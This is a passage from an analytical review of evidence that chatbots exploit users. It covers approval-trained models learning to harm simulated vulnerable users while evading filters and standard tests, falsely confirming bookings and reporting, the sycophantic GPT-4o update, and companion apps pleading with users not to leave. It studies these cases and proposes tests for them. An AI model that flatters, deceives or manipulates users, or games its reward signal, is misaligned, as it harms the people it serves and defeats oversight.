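The 2% was a setting in the experiment, not an estimate of how many real people are vulnerable. Figures for related groups vary widely. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports OpenAI's finding that 0.07% of ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also cites studies suggesting that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. Neither group is the same as the people who would give harmful advice a thumbs-up.

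### Safety training, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the training data.

Next they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions of this filter, including one that graded harm on a five-point scale and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best.

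In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that a booking had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter model had access to the failed booking, and its instructions described hiding errors from the user as a form of deception, but it still did not catch much of this behavior.

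The therapy results are more surprising because the filter did remove most of the clearly harmful conversations, yet the model still learned to produce harmful replies. It seems to have learned from the borderline cases that passed the filter. If the mildest encouragement passes and earns the best ratings, each round of training can move the model a little further toward harmful replies.

Standard tests mostly failed to detect this behaviour. One sycophancy test checks whether the model changes its quiz answers when the user suggests wrong ones. Another checks whether its feedback on a poem, argument or mathematical solution becomes kinder when the user claims to have written it. A third test measures how often the model completes sentences with toxic language. Training often had no effect on the scores, even when every simulated user had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% of them had,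 the therapy model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety examples improved models' test scores without making them safer in the therapy setting.

These tests contain no vulnerable users, so a model that misbehaves only with vulnerable users can pass them. The quiz questions also measure a different kind of agreement, since a chatbot that corrects someone who misnames a capital city can still tell a smoker that quitting is pointless.

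Asking another model to judge the chatbot's conversations worked better when the harm was obvious, as in the therapy and political settings. But the judge has to read the kinds of conversations the chatbot trained on, and usually only the developer has those. An outside auditor would have to guess which users to imitate.

Williams and colleagues also had one of the therapy models write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. The researchers caution that such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. Auditors therefore cannot treat kind words in a model's reasoning as proof that its reply is harmless.

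### What simulated users can't show

The experiments show that training on approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does. The booking tool always failed, and people who took the risky action always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that both are unrealistic. They argue that a few real users who give ratings like these would be enough to cause the harm. This is reasonable, but all the ratings in the experiments came from other models.

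Dezfouli's laboratory adversary also trained on simulated people, but the researchers then tested it on 157 real people. Williams and colleagues judged a similar trial too expensive and ethically difficult, since it would have meant giving real people harmful advice. They cite instead an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human ratings learned to mislead the people rating them. Those raters were checking whether answers and programs were correct, which is much less personal than addiction.

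The simulated users also had no chance to learn from reward. Each one rated only one or two replies, so none could develop a habit of coming back. Training led them to give better ratings, not to use the chatbot more. Training over longer conversations, of up to ten exchanges, was unstable and didn't noticeably increase the harm. The study therefore shows an optimizer selecting harmful outputs, which is part of the first condition for exploitation, but it does not test the second.

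This early study used models that are small by 2026 standards, and its authors expected stronger training methods to make the problem worse. In 2025, evidence began to come from a commercial chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It finished the release the next day. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

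OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the problem, and on Monday started restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. The company later wrote that the update had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI published two explanations for the sycophancy of a GPT‑4o update. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The second, published three days later, explained that the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial by itself, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

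OpenAI described its own diagnosis as an early assessment. Outsiders can't check it because OpenAI hasn't published a version of the update trained without the new signal. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a similar finding from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the update's behaviour:

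| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions and use with other people's | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off |

None of the offline evaluations tested for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but its research on related problems wasn't yet part of the release process. The testers didn't name sycophancy as the problem either, and some were more worried about tone and style. The company relied on good numbers despite a few people's unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

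The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. An independent check has to measure something the model wasn't trained to increase. The testers provided one by comparing the model's behavior with a written description of how it should behave.

Users liked the update in the test but hated it days later. The loudest critics may not have been typical users, and a compliment that pleases someone once can become irritating by the twentieth time. A test that collects ratings of single replies would miss that change. In its first explanation, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

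Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher quoted in Fortune (2025), thought that fully addressing sycophancy would take substantial changes to how companies train models. OpenAI described the older version it restored as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was sycophantic too, and that OpenAI kept it partly to avoid losing recent gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic.

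### Feedback that arrives too late

A case from the following month shows another weakness of the thumbs-down. For nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged a man named Allan Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed more than a million words of their conversation in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*.

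When Brooks realised that none of it was true, he told ChatGPT to report the conversation to OpenAI. ChatGPT assured him that it had sent the case for human review, which it could not do. This closely resembles the false booking confirmations in the Williams experiments, where the user also couldn't see whether the action had happened. The resemblance doesn't prove that training on approval caused ChatGPT's false claim, because language models also make things up for other reasons.

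Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff, who suggested in one reply that he give problematic answers a thumbs-down. By then he had believed those answers for weeks. Someone in his position might well have approved of them at the time, and few people would go back through a million words to change their ratings. Training only on immediate clicks would reward most of the answers in such an episode.

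### Return visits and the choice of model

A company can select for return visits when it chooses which version of a model to release, even if the training signal doesn't include them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe an example from April 2025, based on interviews that they and colleagues at the *New York Times* conducted with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested a handful that scored well for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, known as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

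The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH validated users too readily and pushed too much to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it. In its own account, OpenAI confirms that it looks at usage patterns in these tests, but doesn't mention daily returns in this case.

By then the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said it pays attention to this measure because people come back when they find ChatGPT useful. That is often true, but people also come back for compliments, and a company that tracks only the total can't tell how many return for each reason.

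The pressure to raise use grew later that year. In August OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less flattering and more willing to challenge delusions. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at recognising mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. Researchers at MIT also found a significant improvement, but noted that it still responded poorly when people said they felt addicted to chatbots. Some users complained that the new model was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, warned staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

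In December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Magzter. The report said that training on these signals had significantly raised the number of daily users. According to the report, as quoted in ziyunli's blog post *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI asked ChatGPT users millions of times a day which of two answers they preferred, and trained GPT-4o on the results. Early versions that relied heavily on this data showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning.

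If use rose while the answers became no more accurate, something else brought people back. The reports don't show whether it was flattery or something many people would be happy to have, such as clearer explanations or a friendlier tone.

More evidence may come from the courts. On 12 June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects (Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026)). In October, eight states sued the company, alleging that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable and had it simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it (People's Daily's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)).

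The eight lawsuits are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the states coordinated them and used the same lawyers, and large passages are identical, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI points to its safeguards, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. The most useful documents would be comparisons of candidate models made before a release. If they show that OpenAI repeatedly chose the version with more return visits over one that its testers thought more honest, the selection condition would be hard to dispute.

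### A model rewarded with social media engagement

Developers can also train a language model on engagement instead of ratings. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) presents Walter, a prototype that writes posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. Walter's reward comes from the likes, replies and reposts on earlier posts by human users.

Popular accounts get more reactions whatever they write, so Walter first subtracts each author's usual level, based on their last five posts with links. A post with 30 reactions counts as +20 if its author normally gets 10, and as −20 if its author normally gets 50. Reposts count for more than replies, and replies for more than likes. Walter then rescales the results from 0 to 1.

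When the model writes a new post, the program compares its meaning with that of every earlier post and calculates

reward = the highest value of (similarity × success of the earlier post)

Suppose a new post has a similarity of 0.9 to an earlier post with a success score of 0.3, and a similarity of 0.6 to another with a score of 0.8. The products are 0.27 and 0.48, and the reward is the larger one, 0.48. The model gets a higher reward by writing posts more like the more successful one, though the program penalises copying and repetition.

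Walter learns from what people liked in the past, not from reactions to its own posts. It can therefore learn old tricks for attracting attention but can't discover new ones, whereas an adversary or a feed might. Krishnan and Evans note that high engagement may reflect controversy or manipulation as well as quality, and the reward formula doesn't distinguish between them. If furious posts had done well, Walter would get a higher reward for writing them. If Walter's posts were published and it was trained on the reactions, it would be testing its tricks on the public.

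### Does flattery work through reward learning?

Flattery exploits reward learning if it makes people come back, or makes them do more of whatever earned the praise. A compliment can also earn a thumbs-up without changing anything the user does later. In that case it pleases the user, and may mislead them, but it doesn't exploit reward learning.

The HH test is the most suggestive evidence so far, because it measured return visits by real people, and a properly run A/B test assigns versions at random. But HH differed from the other versions in more than flattery, and some people may have returned because it was better at remembering their projects.

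Flattery could also bring users back by persuading them. A man who believes a chatbot's claim that his formula will change the world has an urgent reason to come back and work on it, even if he gets no pleasure from the praise. If persuasion is the cause, correcting the belief should end the visits, as it apparently did for Brooks. If a user kept returning after he knew his formula was worthless, reward learning would be a better explanation.

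An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by giving two groups the same amount of praise for different things. The chatbot would compliment one group when they shared a personal plan and the other when they asked a factual question. Its answers to both groups would be equally informative. If praise only makes conversations more pleasant, both groups should keep sending the same mix of messages. If praise works through reward learning, the first group should share more plans and the second should ask more factual questions.

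Praise also carries information, since people may conclude that their plans are good or that the chatbot wants to hear them. The researchers could tell half of each group that the compliments follow a fixed rule and have nothing to do with the quality of their plans. If the effect persisted among the people told this, it would be much harder to attribute to persuasion.

Researchers could test whether flattery makes people return more often by randomly assigning them to a flattering or a plain version of a model for a month, then switching everyone to the plain one. If people learn from flattery as they do from other rewards, the flattered group should return more often as the compliments accumulate, and some of the difference should last for a while after the compliments stop.

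None of this would show that people come back more than they want to. In the HH test, users both preferred the answers and returned more often, so there was no sign of wanting without liking. But people who choose the nicer of two replies may not approve of getting such replies for a month. OpenAI now lets people choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of the options is "candid". The company could check whether people who choose it still give more thumbs-ups to flattering replies. If they do, training on those thumbs-ups would make the chatbot more flattering even though they had asked for candor.

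## Companion chatbots, farewells and attachment

Companion chatbots are language models that play a friend, a romantic partner or a fictional character. Most companies that run them earn money from subscriptions, extra purchases or advertising, so they gain when conversations continue. Some of the clearest evidence of how these chatbots keep people talking comes from what happens when a user tries to leave.

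### How companion apps answer a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched real conversations for 60 parting expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". These appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations with two newer companions. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half among some of the longest conversations. Goodbyes therefore come most often from the most engaged users, and they clearly signal that a user is about to leave.

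The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a goodbye from a prepared list. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

| Tactic | What the reply does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
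| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will get by staying | 16% |
| Restraint | Describes holding the user back, or refuses permission to leave | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

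PolyBuzz used at least one of the tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%, the paper's headline figure. The sixth app, Flourish, never used any of them. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the researchers included it as a contrast.

The replies came from real apps, but they were responses to scripted goodbyes after a very short chat. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships by interviewing 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Companions coaxed them to keep talking and claimed to need their care, and one threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. With 16 volunteers, recruited partly from online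 forums, the study can show that this behavior happens but not how often.

### Curiosity and anger, but not enjoyment

To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each person then said goodbye and was randomly given either a neutral reply or one that used one of five tactics. They could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these farewells from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

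| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The paper gives the largest increase in messages as up to 14-fold, but the rounded averages in the table make it nearly 16-fold. The increase is so large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no messages. The most effective tactic kept people for an extra 82 seconds. Its wording also invited an answer, because Jessie said she wanted to say "one more thing" and the user had to write back to find out what it was.

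Participants also rated how they had felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out message. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry people wrote a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect.

The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In 75% of them, the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, as they might be with a human host. When Jessie told one person that they could not go, they offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST".

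The evidence about emotions is weaker than the evidence about messages because people rated their feelings afterwards, and those who had stayed longer might have inferred from staying that they were curious. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, partly addresses this problem. The fear-of-missing-out message raised curiosity to about 68 on a 100-point scale, compared with about 51 for a neutral reply, but didn't significantly change enjoyment. It worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

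Staying longer without expecting to enjoy it looks like wanting without liking, though a withheld secret can keep someone in the conversation the first time they meet the trick, before they have learned anything from reward. Over repeated farewells, users might learn to stay if the "one more thing" were sometimes worth hearing, but they should learn to ignore it if it never were. Each participant said goodbye only once, so the experiments can't show which would happen. They also can't show that people stayed longer than they wanted to in general, because the researchers had told them when to say goodbye.

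Two tactics, restraint and emotional neglect, made people more likely to say they would quit the app, criticise it to others and hold the company liable. The fear-of-missing-out message had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. A company that dropped the tactics its customers complained about could therefore keep the most effective one. However, people gave these responses after imagining a single message, and they might well get tired of a fear-of-missing-out message if they received one every night.

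A companion's promise of a secret is timed much like the free game for departing customers that British gambling guidance warns against.

### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

Experiments lasting a few minutes can't show how attachment develops. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions studied it over four weeks. They enrolled 2,028 British adults and paid them to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. About 90% stayed to the end.

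The chatbot was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, in five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and told users more about themselves over time. The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it processed text. A multiplier from −1 to +1 set the vector's strength and direction. At 0 the model behaved as usual, and negative values made it colder. Steering gave finer control than written instructions, and users couldn't undo it by asking the chatbot to change its manner.

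The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's version, the topic of conversation (personal matters or British policy), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The table compares the warm versions with the cold ones on 100-point scales.

| What people rated | Average difference, warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The warm versions' lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
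| How helpful it was | No significant difference | The comparison stayed stable |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, and faster with warm versions |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, and faster with warm versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after the month |

People found the warm versions less engaging as the weeks passed, but grew sadder about parting from them. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between wanting and liking. The finding is the most direct evidence so far that a chatbot's manner can have this effect, because the researchers changed only the manner and nothing else about how people used the chatbot.

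The evidence has several weaknesses, though. Engagement ratings for the warm versions fell by only about three points over the month and were still higher than those for the cold versions at the end. The rise in sadness came mostly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot, and people are often a little sad when something ends, whether or not they crave it. The question about future companionship is closer to wanting, but it measures an intention. Since the study fixed how often people talked to the chatbot, it couldn't test whether anyone would have used it more than they wanted to.

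The steering vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. In the researchers' tests, sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as the multiplier increased from −1.5 to +1.5, a wider range than the trial used. Some of the attachment may therefore have come from flattery.

So as not to rely only on self-reports, the researchers let people choose at the end whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. They were about twice as likely to do so as people in a parallel study of 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once, though participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies. On average, warm versions of the chatbot did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones.

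Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by how their own ratings had changed, and classed 23% as showing signs of dependency because these people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This isn't a diagnosis, and the 23% includes people who talked to cold versions. Roughly 25% of people fitted the pattern with a warm version and 21% with a cold one, so the warm versions produced one additional case for every 23 people. A warm version combined with personal topics produced one additional case for every 11 people.

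The warm versions had no measurable effect on wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of ±0.05 standard deviations, so a large benefit or harm is unlikely for people like the participants. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Memory of earlier conversations mostly had no effect.

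People liked the moderately warm version, at a multiplier of 0.5, best, and it also produced more attachment than warmer or colder versions. The researchers had GPT-4.1 grade 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored about the same as Llama at a multiplier of 0.28. A developer that adjusted a chatbot's warmth to please people in their first conversation could easily end up near the level that produces the most attachment.

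### A month with ChatGPT

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a similar trial for the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which paired text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI had never before studied its users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

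The researchers measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change, because it had no group that went without a chatbot, and a holiday or a change of season could have had the same effect.

Among people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those with text. The differences in dependence were about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and the advantages disappeared among heavier users. The voices also led people to talk for longer, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Comparing only people with equal use leaves out any effect of this extra time, so it is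 no longer a clean randomised comparison.

The trial's best-known result is that the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end, socialised less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers allowed for their scores at the start. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so it may not have caused these differences. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week, for example, might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 papers that linked chatbot use and loneliness in both directions.

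The two trials don't agree well about personal conversations. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed personal matters came to rely on the chatbot more than those who discussed policy. Fang and colleagues found that people assigned personal topics were a little less dependent than those who chose their own. The comparison groups and the questions about dependence differed, so both results may be right. But neither trial supports a simple rule that emotional conversations cause dependence.

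### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

Companies can look for attachment among all their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15% of people who used ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people.

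OpenAI based the estimate on a written guide to what counts as emotional reliance. The guide distinguishes healthy use from signs of reliance, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. A detection system then checks conversations for those signs.

OpenAI warns that catching enough of the real cases means accepting some false alarms. As with gambling screens, the false alarms could outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 50 of every 100,000 users are unhealthily attached, and that the system catches 40 of them but wrongly flags 110 others. It would flag 150 people, or 0.15%, and almost three-quarters of the flags would be wrong. The system can also miss people who are deeply attached but never write anything that reveals it. The true figure could therefore be higher or lower, and OpenAI published no error rates for the detection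 system that would show which.

The 0.15% is compatible with the 23% in the British trial because the two figures measure different things in different groups. OpenAI looked for visible signs of a serious problem among everyone who opened ChatGPT that week, including people who asked it only one question. Kirk and colleagues looked for small changes in the ratings given by people they paid to talk to a chatbot every weekday. In their survey before the trial, 4% of people said they used AI for companionship or emotional support every day.

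OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had cut undesirable replies in these conversations by about 80%. On a set of deliberately difficult conversations, its automated grader scored the new model's replies as 97% compliant with company policy, up from 50%. Clinicians found a smaller improvement, judging that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. Across emotional reliance and the other mental health topics, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. These figures measure the model's replies, not whether users became less attached.

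OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to the standard tests it runs before releasing a model. Such attention had been rare. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched AI developers' technical documents from 2022 to 2025 and found that the documents gave little attention to addiction. They also found only two papers on it at the leading AI research conferences. Their keyword search of titles and abstracts would have missed papers that use other words, such as "attachment", but is unlikely to have missed a large field.

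### Is it addiction?

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, argue that chatbot addiction is real and takes several forms. They analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums and found three types:

- In escapist roleplay, people become absorbed in stories that they act out with a chatbot.
- In pseudosocial companionship, they treat the chatbot as a friend or partner.
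- In the epistemic rabbit hole, they can't stop asking it questions.

In the researchers' view, all the types involve a chatbot that, like a genie, gives people exactly what they want with almost no effort. Users described failed attempts to stop and conflicts with the rest of their lives, which are recognised components of behavioural addiction. The strategies that helped them recover seemed to vary by type. For example, a substitute activity may work better for people hooked on roleplay. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), UBC's announcement of the study, suggests that chatbot design could be partly to blame.

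The researchers found the posts by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession". This is a sensible way to collect descriptions of a rare problem, but it guarantees that most people in the sample will describe themselves as addicted. The posts show that some people feel unable to stop using chatbots and believe this is hurting them, but they can't establish how common the problem is, whether a clinician would agree, or whether an earlier depression caused both the distress and the chatbot use.

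Sceptics doubt that chatbot addiction is a distinct disorder. *People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) challenged the idea of "ChatGPT addiction". Critics say there is too little evidence that chatbot use damages people's lives, and worry about turning ordinary behaviour into an illness. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more recent review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, which covers 12 studies of robots and chatbots. The review concluded that people can form meaningful bonds with these systems, but that the studies don't establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

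De Freitas takes a different view, arguing that users of AI companions show all four signs of attachment recognized in psychology, according to an article from Harvard. The signs are wanting to stay close to someone, missing them when apart, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. Part of his evidence is a study of 14 Replika users, a very small sample for a general claim.

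Users' reactions when a company changes a companion can be read as evidence of either addiction or attachment. After Replika removed erotic roleplay, users described grief, anger and loss. The clinical review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (2026) compares these reactions to withdrawal, but says they may not amount to a diagnosable condition. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a newer study in which some users also grieved after an update to their companion's personality. Grief fits attachment at least as well as addiction, since people grieve for friends without being addicted to them. Some of the anger may simply have come from customers losing a feature they valued.

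Questionnaires haven't settled the matter either. Researchers have usually adapted them from scales for social media or smartphone addiction, or written their own. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some of the new scales may confuse emotional dependence with functional dependence. A programmer who would struggle to finish her work without a chatbot could score highly without feeling any bond with it. Another 2026 review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, describes research in which people felt "incomplete" when they couldn't use AI. Feeling incomplete seems closer to an emotional bond, but it doesn't show that their lives were worse as a result.

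The sceptics who doubt that there is a new disorder have the stronger case, at least for now. To establish one, researchers would have to follow people over time and show lasting damage that depression, loneliness or a general problem with internet use doesn't explain better. But a design can exploit people without causing a disorder, and the controlled trials come closest to testing for exploitation because they can show what a particular design does to people.

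### Trained, prompted or written?

De Freitas and colleagues recorded what the companions wrote, but did not establish whether the farewell tactics came from training or from developers' instructions, or whether the designers knew how common the tactics were.

Shen and colleagues quote a message that Character.AI showed people deleting their accounts, which warned that they would lose "the love that we shared". The message was part of the app's account menu, not a chatbot's reply, so someone at the company presumably wrote or approved at least this appeal to emotion.

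Written instructions can also make a chatbot more engaging. Fang and colleagues created their engaging voice by giving ChatGPT different standing instructions, and people talked to that version longest. On some companion apps, the instructions may come from other users. Character.ai advertises millions of user-created characters, and one described as a jealous boyfriend will probably object when someone says goodbye. For Character.ai, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the audit used popular characters shown on the screen. If an app promotes the characters that people talk to most, it may favour clingy ones even though nobody trained the model to be clingy.

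Training on user approval is another plausible cause. Williams and colleagues showed that it can teach a model to encourage harmful behaviour in simulated users. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually collect ratings from single conversations, where a warm manner is most appealing. Across the 100 models they graded, relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. This fits their explanation, but companies may also have deliberately trained their chatbots to be friendlier.

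A model might learn to plead with users to stay without being rewarded for it. Language models learn from human writing, in which lovers often beg each other not to leave, and a model playing a lover may imitate them.

The source of a chatbot's plea to stay matters for deciding whether a company is exploiting its users' reward learning, even though it makes no difference to the person trying to log off. Exploitation requires that an optimizer selected the behaviour. A plea that a model copied from romance novels, and that nobody tested, would not qualify. If the company compared two versions of the chatbot and kept the pleading one because its users stayed longer, the same words would meet that condition.

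## Which measurable signs carry over, and how to test for them

Signs that an AI system exploits its users, such as a chatbot pleading with a user to stay, can have innocent causes. This table compares six signs that evaluators could look for.

| Sign | Where it appeared | Strength of the evidence | Data needed for an AI system | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards timed to predicted choices | Laboratory algorithms, including Dezfouli's adversary | Strong in a task of 100 presses, untested in products | The system's forecasts, the rewards it placed (including those users missed), and users' choices | A tutor encourages students when they are about to give up |
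| Replies that resist a user's attempt to stop | Companion apps' farewells | Strong that people stay longer once, none on repeated farewells | Replies to goodbyes and cancellations, and what users did next | The user is in danger, or left something unfinished |
| Different treatment of vulnerable users | Chatbots trained on simulated users | Strong in simulation, untested on real people | Matched conversations that differ only in signs of vulnerability | Some people need different advice |
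| Misjudged benefit | Losses disguised as wins on slot machines | Strong that the design causes the error, weaker that the error prolongs play | Users' estimates and a record of what they got | People count badly |
| Use that persists as enjoyment falls | Drug research and the month-long trial of warmer chatbots | Good for drugs, weak for chatbots because the trial fixed how often people used them | Repeated ratings from people who can use the system as much as they like | The system is dull but useful |
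| Demand for limits | The experiment that let people limit their screen time | Strong that people overuse social media, weak on whether feeds cause it | Offers of an effective limit to a random sample of users | An exam is coming up |

The table leaves out unpredictable rewards because RaCaS steered people with a regular pattern, and many harmless activities reward people unpredictably. It also leaves out near-misses because experiments haven't reliably shown that they prolong play.

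No single sign covers all three conditions for exploitation. Rewards timed to predicted choices are evidence of what an optimizer selected. Demand for limits is evidence that people use a system more than they endorse. The third condition, that the timing causes the overuse, has to be tested with an experiment.

Misjudged benefit is probably the easiest sign to carry over, provided the evaluator can check the user's estimate. A programmer could estimate how many of a chatbot's last 20 suggestions ran without changes, and the evaluator could compare her estimate with her editing history. A student could predict her score on a test that she then takes without the chatbot. As with slot machines, the evaluator also needs a comparison version of the product.

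### A test for hidden rewards

Suppose a language app gives bonus points in two modes, written exercises and chats with an AI character. The company says that each mode carries a bonus on 25 of every 100 turns, and its totals confirm this. One student chooses the written exercises on 30 of her 100 turns. If the app placed the bonuses at random, she would collect a quarter of 30, or 7.5, on average. The standard deviation would be

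√(30 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 70/99) ≈ 2.0

The fraction 70/99 makes the spread a little smaller than it would be for independent draws, because the app always places exactly 25 bonuses.

The student collects only 2. If the app placed bonuses at random, she would collect 2 or fewer about once in 270 cases, so it has probably been placing the exercise bonuses on turns when she was likely to be chatting. The company's total of 25 looks fair because it includes the bonuses she never found.

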